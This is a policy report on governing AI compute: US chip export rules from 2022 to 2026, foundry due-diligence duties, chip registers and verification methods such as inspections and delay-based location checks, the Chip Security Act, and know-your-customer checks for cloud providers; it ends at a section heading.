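The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country, but exempted many sales to 18 close partners such as Japan and Britain. Licence applications for countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. The rule capped most other countries at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small purchases under the low-volume exception did not count towards the cap, and companies that met security standards could obtain separate authorisations to build large data centres.

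A developer that put a country's whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into a single cluster could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months at 40% utilisation. Even the 1,700 chips allowed under the low-volume exception could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in less than six months. The caps would have kept most countries far behind the United States in total compute, but would not have prevented individual training runs at the frontier of early 2025.

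The caps were never tested in practice. According to JD Supra (2025), sellers did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule. Officials drafted another system of worldwide tiers in March 2026, but the rule BIS issued in November did not adopt one. A&O Shearman describe the administration's approach as narrower controls on particular destinations and uses.

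In January 2026, BIS loosened its policy on China to allow case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the H200 among the eligible products. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 TPP, is well above the TPP limit.

Applicants must meet several conditions set out in the Federal Register. The seller must show that the exports will not take chips or foundry capacity away from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. Baker McKenzie adds that a third party in the United States must test the product.

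The 50% limit on Chinese sales rises with American sales. If Nvidia shipped one million H200s to American customers, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000, with more than a quarter of the computing capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A fixed cap would have restricted China's total more reliably. The percentage protects the American lead in each eligible product, and the conditions on supply protect American buyers from shortages. None of the listed conditions restricts what a Chinese developer may train with the chips.

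| Design | Sales that needed a licence | Limit on quantity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | To China | None | Revised in October 2023 |
| October 2023 | To about 40 countries, and to companies with Chinese parents anywhere | None | Basis of the current rules |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | To almost every country, with exceptions | 790 million TPP for most countries over three years | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
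| January 2026 | To China and Macau, with easier review for H200-class chips | Half of US shipments of the same product | Case-by-case review continues |
| November 2026 | To five more countries, and from foundries working for unapproved designers | None on sales | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### The destinations added in November 2026

The November 2026 rule extends the licence requirement for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the risk of diversion, meaning that lawfully sold chips could end up with buyers in China or other restricted countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

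Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the new total at about 45 countries, far fewer than under the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for most of the world. But buyers in the five new countries get a less favourable review than buyers in some countries that have long been on the list. A&O Shearman report a presumption of approval for countries that the EAR place in groups D:1 and D:4 over national security or missile concerns, unless they are also under an arms embargo. Singapore is in neither group and is not under an arms embargo, but it gets case-by-case review because BIS worries about where the chips will go next.

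For the five countries, officials consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. The last two depend on the government rather than the buyer, so a company in Jakarta that knows all its customers could still do badly on both. This gives governments a reason to improve their controls, and BIS says it may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

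Exporters do not need a licence for the five countries when the final recipient or user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States. In return, the exporter must report each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review, these reports include the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, any other users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS therefore learns where the chips went after they ship and does not have to approve each sale in advance.

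The United Arab Emirates has its own terms. In July 2026 the United States moved the country into A:5, its group of trusted partners. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) called it the first Arab country to receive that status. Under the November rule, most sales of advanced chips there still need a licence, but with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if BIS has already approved the recipient and all the users by name. Holland & Knight describe the licence requirement as new, while Legal 500 say the rule preserves the favourable treatment of July. Both descriptions are fair, because membership of A:5 would normally have removed the requirement.

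If goods were already on their way, sellers had 30 days from publication to complete the shipment under the old terms, according to A&O Shearman.

### Why foundries have duties of their own

Licensing is simplest when an American company designs and sells the chip. Nvidia, for example, knows how powerful its chips are and has a lot to lose by breaking US law. A foreign designer may do no business in America and have a strong incentive to understate what its chip can do. It can have TSMC make the chips in Taiwan and ship them to it without an American seller.

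The foundry is better placed to notice because it has the design files, can estimate the transistor count and knows how many wafers the customer has ordered. TSMC makes most advanced chips, so a duty on that one company also covers most of the world's designers. A 2024 case shows the problem. The research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside an AI accelerator sold by Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC could not lawfully supply with such chips. The order had reportedly come through another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

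The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. It reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to assume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

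The 2025 rule gave foundries and packagers three ways to do so. The designer could be one that BIS had approved or that counted as authorised, the foundry could package the chip itself and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company could give the same attestation. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a phone processor has about 20 billion, so the test lets most phone chips through. The count applies to the finished package because a designer could otherwise order several small dies from one company and have another join them into a large chip.

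The November 2026 rule removes the two attestation routes for foreign designers that are located in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or the five new countries, or whose parent company is headquartered there. The foundry must check both location and parentage, so a French company's subsidiary in Singapore could lose access to these routes. In general, the designer itself must now be approved or authorised. Otherwise, even a small phone chip could face the presumption.

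A second change requires a foundry or packager to get a licence to ship a restricted data-centre chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain groups of partner countries can qualify as authorised. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot qualify and must obtain individual approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for approval applications to 31 December 2026. Eligible designers who apply by then can remain authorised for another 180 days, so the full effect on them may not be visible until mid-2027.

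These duties do not affect two kinds of chips. The United States has little practical power over chips that China's SMIC makes for Chinese designers, although SMIC's share of the foundry market is small. American designers such as Google count as authorised and can order as many advanced chips for their own data centres as TSMC will make.

### Lost sales, delay and foreign rivals

Chip companies object that the controls cost them sales. After the US government imposed the licence requirement on the H20, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in a single quarter for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Supporters reply that when chips are scarce, a company can use the same production capacity to make chips for other customers. This is reasonable for a standard product such as the H200, since memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. It applied poorly to the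 H20s already in stock, because Nvidia had designed them for the Chinese market and few other customers wanted them. The argument would also be weaker if supply caught up with demand.

Delay affects lawful buyers too. A data-centre company may have land, power and financing ready months before it knows whether its chips will arrive. Legal 500 points out that the November rule does not explain which factors will decide case-by-case applications for data centres, or what happens to an existing data centre that applies for a required licence but has no decision within the 90 days allowed. Presumptions of approval and lists of approved companies, the usual answer to delay, are meant to let officials spend their time on doubtful cases. They help established companies most, because a new chip designer in Israel, for example, has no record to rely on and cannot start from authorised status.

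The industry's broadest objection is that foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers. When the AI Diffusion Rule appeared, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association said it risked giving important markets to America's competitors. One reply is that China was already trying to replace American chips before 2022, so sales to China would not have guaranteed its long-term dependence. Another reply is that most foreign designers still need TSMC, which the foundry rules cover. Both replies are stronger in the near term than in the long term, and neither shows how many buyers in places such as Malaysia would accept a weaker chip to avoid a licence.

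### A veto for Congress

The administration can currently change a review policy without a vote in Congress, as it did for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill introduced by Representative Brian Mast, would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other adversaries. Congress would then have 30 days to review the sale and could pass a resolution to block it, much as it can with large arms sales.

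The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026. Committee approval does not make a bill law, and the accounts of the licensing process that A&O Shearman and Legal 500 published in November 2026 mention no such review by Congress. Morrison Foerster reported the same month that observers expected intense congressional oversight of the administration's policy on chip diversion. The bill would give Congress, in addition to the officials who license sales, a chance to refuse sales to rival states, but it would not create any review of sales to American developers.

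### Nationality and the danger of a training run

BIS justifies the November rule with what sound like concerns about AI safety, warning that advanced models could help to develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and spread disinformation. But its licences depend on the buyer's nationality and the risk that chips will reach a restricted country. A hospital in Singapore would need an export licence for a single server, while an American start-up with weak security could buy 100,000 B200s for a site in Texas and begin the largest training run in history without one.

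Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. They need no export licence for data centres at home or in most partner countries, and can use the reporting exception in the five countries added in November. Refusing licences to foreign buyers therefore does not cover most of their hardware. Export licences can still reduce danger by keeping chips from hostile governments, and American developers are subject to other laws, including California's SB 53.

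The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest American licensing came to a check on safety. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving access to those who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". JD Supra mentions baseline security obligations for approved data centres. These obligations mainly concerned theft and diversion, so a data centre could have met them in full while its tenant trained a model that was itself dangerous.

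A licence conditional on safe training would first have to cover domestic sales. Export law does not give BIS a general power to license purchases inside the United States, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. The monthly reports on sales to American companies identify the owner and the number of chips, but a licence application would need to state which developer will use them, the largest training run it plans and whether it will connect them to an existing cluster. The regulator would need staff who could judge this information and an agreed standard for refusing a licence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers a simple standard based on the amount of computation. A government that wanted to permit large runs under supervision would have to decide which tests a model must pass during training, how securely the developer must store it and which results would require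 the developer to stop.

The buyer's plans can change after the sale, so the license conditions would have to last as long as the chips were in use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. An annual report could arrive after a dozen such runs, and even a monthly report might arrive after a run had finished. Developers would have to give notice before starting a run, and inspectors or technical monitoring would have to confirm that the notices were complete.

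A regulator could punish a developer for breaking a promise by refusing to license its next chip order. This could seriously threaten a leading company, which must keep buying newer chips to compete, but it would matter much less to a buyer that needed only one cluster. It would also not affect developers that rent chips, unless the license conditions bound both the owner and the tenant.

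## Keeping a register of chips and checking it

An export licence covers a single sale. To find out where the chips are a year later, officials need a record of who has them and a way to check it. The United States has no general register of AI chips, although a bill that was close to passing in December 2026 would let the Commerce Department start one for exported chips.

### The life of an entry

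In the earlier example, a server builder in Texas sells 512 H200s to a cloud company in Malaysia. A complete register would have a separate entry for each chip, and several companies would update that entry over the chip's life.

Nvidia, as the designer, would create the entry when the chip left the packaging plant, giving its serial number, model and TPP. TSMC could separately report how many units it had packaged, so officials could compare that count with the number of entries. Registering chips at manufacture would also cover those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which a report at the point of sale would miss.

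Whenever the chip changed hands, the seller would report the transfer and the buyer would confirm it. The H200 might change hands four times, going from Nvidia to the server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally the cloud company. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that there are only a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, but many small resellers around the world. Reports would be most likely to go missing among the resellers.

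The cloud company would then record itself as the holder, name its parent company and give the address of the data centre. Many owners keep their chips in a building that another company runs, an arrangement called colocation, so the entry would need to name both companies.

The holder would confirm at fixed intervals that it still had the chip at that address. American rules used to contain a small version of this duty. Data centres that BIS approved as "validated end users" had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Holland & Knight list this scheme among the export rules that BIS removed in November 2026.

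Finally, the holder would report when it scrapped the chip, ideally with a certificate from the recycler, because a smuggler could report a working chip as scrapped. The other checks depend on these reports. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If holders never reported such replacements, after four years about 1.8% of entries would refer to discarded chips, and officials could not distinguish them from smuggled ones.

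### From a directory of owners to a clause in a bill

Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), as part of a system for verifying that anyone training AI stayed within set limits. Chips would store evidence of what they had trained, and inspectors would use the directory to make sure nobody was building up a hidden stock of chips.

Later proposals applied the idea to export controls. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis recommended that BIS require registration of chips at manufacture and a report of each transfer. Registration looked simple because Nvidia and AMD sold more than 95% of high-end AI chips, so BIS would have to supervise only two or three American companies. Reporting transfers was harder because the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them, and Convergence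 Analysis expected allies to object to American surveillance if the United States tried.

The group also thought that Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon. By June 2026, however, Representative Bill Huizenga had offered a bill with an optional register as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Secretary "may" keep a record of exported AI chips, with each chip's location and current user, but does not have to. The Secretary could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory, since governments could also use it to verify a future treaty.

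### Sellers' lists and holders' lists

Nvidia knows how many chips it shipped and who bought them, but it may not know where they go after the first sale. A register that relies on sellers needs reports from only a few companies, and they have a lot to lose by lying. But it only counts past shipments, so it doesn't show which chips are in a building today. Avellar and Grunewald find the same limitation in the licence applications and export filings that BIS already holds.

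Holders know where the chips are now, but there are many more holders than suppliers. A holder that has diverted its chips also has the strongest reason to file a false report or none at all, so a register that relies on holders' reports needs to be backed by penalties.

Officials learn most by comparing the sellers' list with the holder's. If sellers report delivering 512 chips to a company and the company declares 448, officials can ask about the other 64. With only the company's list, they would have no reason for suspicion.

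On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres, as holders of the chips, to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, they would also have to disclose their locations, operators and largest cloud customers. Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. A single declaration at import would not reveal such shipments, and the government intends to monitor data centres throughout their operation.

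Johari explained in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that the duty would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. It would help enforce American policy towards China, but it would not show Malaysia everyone who could train a dangerous model there, because the register would omit large clusters of weaker, uncontrolled chips. The Malaysian government expected to present the bill to Parliament in 2027.

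On 1 December Johari told Parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Customs officials wanted the names so they could create records and watch for later shipments abroad. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reports that the authorities were already struggling to enforce the new American rules without them.

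Malaysia lacked this information because nobody had required operators to provide it. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times, said that most operators had also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that colocation companies might not know who used the chips in their buildings. He recommended a confidential reporting system, which would protect commercial secrets but also prevent outsiders from spotting errors.

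The US government should now be able to supply part of the list, because the licence applications and monthly reports required since November identify the buyers. Chips that arrived earlier will be harder to trace, since many could be sold without a licence.

Electricity figures are a poor substitute for a register of chips. Tom's Hardware gives rated power of 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 for a B200, so GPUs with a combined rating of 7 megawatts could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. The B200s would have about 60% more computing power. Actual consumption also varies with the work the chips do and the cooling they need. Large discrepancies would still be informative. For example, a company that declared 10,000 H100s in service but used only one megawatt would need to explain the difference.

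### Five ways to check an entry

Avellar and Grunewald, in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for checks that could begin within about a year. They considered three kinds of opponent: state-backed buyers, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers who supply forbidden destinations. They based their ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Used before? |
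|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Low | In similar forms |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Yes |
| Video inspection or walkthrough | Medium | Moderate | In similar forms |
| Random return request | High | Moderate | No |
| Delay-based location verification | High | Low | No |

An auditor who traces documents picks chips at random and follows each one through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs to the final data centre. The parties, dates and quantities should agree at every step. The method is cheap because software can do much of the comparison, but a smuggler can forge papers or hide behind a shell company. Once a foreign company resells the chips, the auditor may also need records that only another government can demand. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document tracing mainly as a way to confirm that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited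 buyers.

In an on-site inspection, officials visit the building and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register. They can also see whether the site is big enough for the chips supposedly there. Inspections take a lot of staff and travel, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. The main weakness is that a site can be staged. In the 2026 Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that dummy servers with copied labels were used to do this. An inspector can counter staging by switching on a chip and confirming its identity through the secret key its maker stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a label.

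Advance notice makes an inspection easier to stage, because the holder has time to borrow servers from another site. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act refers only to "periodic" audits, which could be predictable. She would add random or very short-notice visits, like those nuclear inspectors make.

Inspecting by video saves the cost of travel. The holder can install fixed cameras, or an employee can carry one through the building while the auditor gives directions. The auditor may choose a rack on the spot or ask the employee to hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording as live video. But a capable opponent could generate false video in real time or film a different building. Fixed cameras can film each other to reveal tampering, but they must already be in place and cover the right racks.

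In a random return request, the official asks the holder to send in a particular chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the holder 24 to 48 hours to get it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check its identity and send it back. BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime. The holder avoids an inspection, and data centres already have procedures for swapping chips. The government would need secure storage and trained staff, so the programme might start in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

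The deadline makes this check more convincing, but not certain. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler might be able to bring one chip back within two days. Requiring an established courier to collect the chip at the registered address would make this harder. Requesting several hundred chips at once would make it harder still, but would also disrupt an honest company more.

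None of these checks can find a chip that never entered the register. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on checking known facilities in Iraq and missed its secret weapons programme. Comparing chip production totals with register entries would help to reveal omissions, as would whistleblowers and searches for unexplained data centres.

### How many chips to check

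Officials can detect large-scale diversion from a modest random sample. If a share *p* of the registered chips is missing and officials check *n* at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips on a register are missing, each random check has a 95% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that 59 checks in a row all do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 checks have a slightly more than 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, officials need 299 checks for the same chance. These numbers would be almost the same for a register of 100,000 chips and one of ten million.

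The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a missing chip. If a false label or video sometimes passes the check, officials have to multiply *p* by the share of missing chips that the check would expose. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

| Share of chips missing | Check exposes every missing chip | Exposes half | Exposes one in ten |
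|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

Officials who did not know that smugglers could fool checks would be overconfident in the results. If 5% of chips were missing, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, assuming no check was fooled. That chance would fall to 78% if smugglers could fool half the checks on missing chips, and to 26% if they could fool nine in ten.

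Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the deception succeeds or fails independently at each check. A smuggler may have one trick that works against every check of the same kind. If there is a 50% chance of that, repeating the check can never raise the probability of discovery above 50%. A different kind of check could, which is a good reason to combine methods. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using response delays as a continuous first check, with occasional video checks and visits when something looks wrong.

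Sampling also produces false alarms. If 1.8% of entries refer to discarded chips, about five of 299 checks will fail even when nobody has smuggled anything. A failed check should therefore lead to an inquiry before anyone treats it as evidence of an offence.

Small diversions are much harder to detect. In a register of one million H100s, officials would need about 3,900 checks for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 758 chips, the size of a cluster at the American remote-access threshold. To detect the loss of 16, the draft treaty's limit, they would have to check about 170,000, or one chip in six. Officials therefore cannot enforce so low a limit by randomly sampling the whole register, but they could improve their chances by concentrating on risky holders, since smugglers are likely to take many chips from the same place.

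### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification uses the limit on how fast signals travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a signal goes to a chip and back in one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away by fibre.

The check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a landmark server in Singapore would need at least 26 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return. A reply within ten milliseconds would rule out mainland China.

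Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the necessary firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop. A network of landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100.

An owner can add delay by routing signals indirectly, which makes the chip's location less certain. A private high-speed line can make the chip seem closer to a landmark than it is if the landmark's operator has assumed ordinary internet speeds. An attacker who takes over a landmark can falsify the measurements. Chips can't respond while they are in a warehouse or on a ship, so the method would miss a diversion before installation.

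Given these weaknesses, the "high" rating seems too generous when the buyer has state backing. The method should work better against ordinary smugglers, provided the rules treat a chip that doesn't respond for a long time as having failed the check. A fault could explain why one chip stopped responding, but a company would find it hard to explain why 500 stopped in the same week.

### Licences that the chip enforces

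Officials still have to act when a location check fails. Offline licensing would instead make the chip stop working unless its holder had current permission. James Petrie described a version for existing chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024).

The regulator would issue a separate licence for each chip, in the form of a small digital file signed with the regulator's secret key. The chip's firmware would check the signature and then unlock normal operation. When the licence expired, the chip would stop working until the holder loaded a new one. The holder could download the file on another computer and copy it to the chip, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

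A licence could expire after a set time or a set amount of computation. A 90-day licence would leave time for six training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster of 20,000 H100s, since each run would take about 15 days at 40% utilisation. A licence for 10²⁰ FLOP per chip would run out after about three days of training, so the regulator could stop a run partway by refusing to renew the licence. But chips used to answer customers' questions would use up their allowance too. The regulator would have to renew licences every few days for ordinary businesses, and a breakdown in the licensing system could shut those businesses down.

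The chip also could not reliably identify dangerous work. A regulator would have to decide on renewals based on what it knew about the holder and the holder's plans, so offline licensing would still need an accurate register.

Petrie estimated that chips with the right security features could support a basic version within a year. These are mainly checks that reject unauthorised firmware, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory. Public documents suggested that the H100 had them. But holders of chips already in use would have to install the new firmware, and those hiding something could refuse. A skilled attacker with physical access might also defeat the system, although doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be much harder than on one.

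No major AI chip is known to require a government licence of this kind. A stronger version would need tamper-resistant hardware, and the regulator would need an office to issue licences and a very secure place to keep its signing key. Ansari estimates that developing such chips and getting enough of them into use would take years.

### The backdoor objection

Some security specialists say any compulsory mechanism of this sort gives attackers a new target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American companies and government agencies use the same chips as foreign buyers. A hacker who found a flaw in the location system might learn where sensitive American computers were or, worse, disable them. The article also criticises a provision in the Senate bill that would require officials to study ways to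 modify how certain chips function.

Huizenga's June text contains a partial answer. It directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when assessing stronger mechanisms. Under the text, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that disables a chip outside an approved area) or anything that meaningfully weakens cybersecurity, but such controls aren't expressly prohibited. Supporters of delay-based checks can add that advanced chips already have the keys needed to identify themselves, so the extra software could be limited to replying to a landmark.

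The objection is much stronger against offline licensing. A flaw in a location system might reveal where a chip is or let its owner misreport its location. An attacker who stole the signing key for offline licences could unlock smuggled chips, and one who interfered with renewals could shut down lawful data centres. Careful design would reduce these risks, but it could not remove the ability to disable chips, because that is the purpose of the mechanism.

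Foreign buyers may object even if the mechanism is secure. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. An American tracking requirement would give buyers another reason to consider other suppliers, although with it in place the US government might also allow sales it would otherwise refuse. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary would be asked to consider this kind of flexibility.

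### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

As introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make licence holders report credible information that a chip had moved from its approved location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a slower version in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the act in November.

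It was still not law in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Under Huizenga's June text, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Periodic on-site audits would qualify, as would regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips, so the mechanism need not involve tracking on the chip. Rehman quotes the March text as saying that the final rule "includes" a requirement to tell BIS about failed checks, but the June text says only that it "may include" one. The June wording may not be final, though Eastland's sources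 say the final negotiations changed little.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

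Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. On 30 November it said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the software as free. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. During an audit, the holder can use this data to show BIS where its chips are. The software works with the H100's generation of chips, but it uses a chip's secret keys to confirm its identity only on the two newer generations.

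Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if all were B200s, 100,000 GPUs would provide only about 2% of the Nvidia computing capacity implied by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Nvidia also planned physical inspections after delivery, but had announced neither a timetable for the software requirement nor a penalty for refusing it. The requirement makes the seller responsible for keeping a continuing record of its customers' chips, so the requirement's value will depend partly on whether Nvidia reports problems that could reduce its sales.

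Huizenga's text excludes chips inside the United States, so any record kept under it would omit the American data centres where companies such as Microsoft and Google run much of their hardware. That fits an attempt to keep chips from China, but a government concerned about dangerous training by anyone would need to register domestic chips too. Location data also leaves out remote customers, since a company in Shenzhen can use a chip over the internet while the chip stays at its registered address in Malaysia.

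## Controlling rented compute through cloud providers

A limit on owning chips achieves little if anyone can rent them. If a country required a permit to own more than 16 H100s, a developer without one could still rent 20,000 for 15 days and complete a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $22 million. Buying the same chips would cost more than $600 million at 2025 prices, so many developers would rent even if there were no limit on ownership.

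American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but did not clearly stop them from renting time on chips in other countries, which they have done on a large scale. The National Law Review reports that demand fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Singapore cloud company called Aolani planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Associated Press (2026) names another Singapore provider, Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips to China as well as renting them out.

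In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argue that regulators can control rented compute more precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit how much each customer gets and suspend access at any time.

Disconnecting a customer stops only future computation. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a customer who has already downloaded a recent copy can continue training elsewhere. The provider would have to disconnect the customer early, or also block downloads, to keep a dangerous model from its developer.

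### What a provider can do and see

Egan and Heim took the idea of know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking. Before granting a company access to large amounts of compute, a cloud provider would check its registration, trace its owners up to the ultimate parent and ask what it plans to run. They proposed a compute threshold that would change with the technology, so that the checks covered frontier developers but not most other customers. The checks were meant to let the government see who was developing the most advanced AI and to close loopholes in export controls.

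*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers. They would protect the systems they host from theft, keep records for the government, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. They could do much of this with information they already collect to run their business.

Bills are the simplest example. A provider charges for chip-hours, and these set an upper limit on how much computation the customer can have done:

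largest possible FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP a second

An H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour with 16-bit numbers. A customer would therefore need at least 2.8 million H100-hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 7 million at a realistic 40% utilisation. Using 8-bit numbers would halve both figures. A customer that used only one million hours cannot have trained a model above the threshold at that provider. If it used ten million, it might have trained one or spent the time running a finished model for the public.

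Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers can often distinguish training a model from running it for users, without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at regular intervals for weeks. Chips running a model for users usually work in smaller groups, and their workload rises and falls over the day.

| Information | How the provider gets it | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
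|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Company documents and registries | Who signed the contract and who owns the customer | Whether the customer is a front, or works for someone else |
| Chip-hours | Billing records | The largest training run that was possible | What the customer used the hours for |
| Network traffic and power use | Normal operation of the machines | Whether the work looks like training | What the model is learning; whether the customer has disguised the work |
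| Intended use | The customer's own statement | What the customer has promised | Whether the statement is true |

Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from other work. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. A provider that rents out whole machines without its own monitoring software on them has less information for telling them apart. It can still measure power use and the traffic between machines, but a determined customer could generate useless traffic to mislead it.

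A provider usually cannot tell whether a training run is dangerous. Training on the genetic sequences of viruses could produce much the same power use and traffic as training on legal documents. To find out more, the provider would have to examine the customer's programs and data, which may contain trade secrets or medical records. The alternative is to ask the developer for documents and test results, but the regulator would then need its own experts to judge them.

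Providers also have a commercial reason not to check customers too closely, since the customers most likely to exceed a threshold pay the most. A voluntary scheme would put careful providers at a disadvantage. A law requiring checks would also have to specify when a provider must cut off a customer, because doing so by mistake could shut down a hospital's software or ruin months of legitimate work.

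### The American proposal of January 2024

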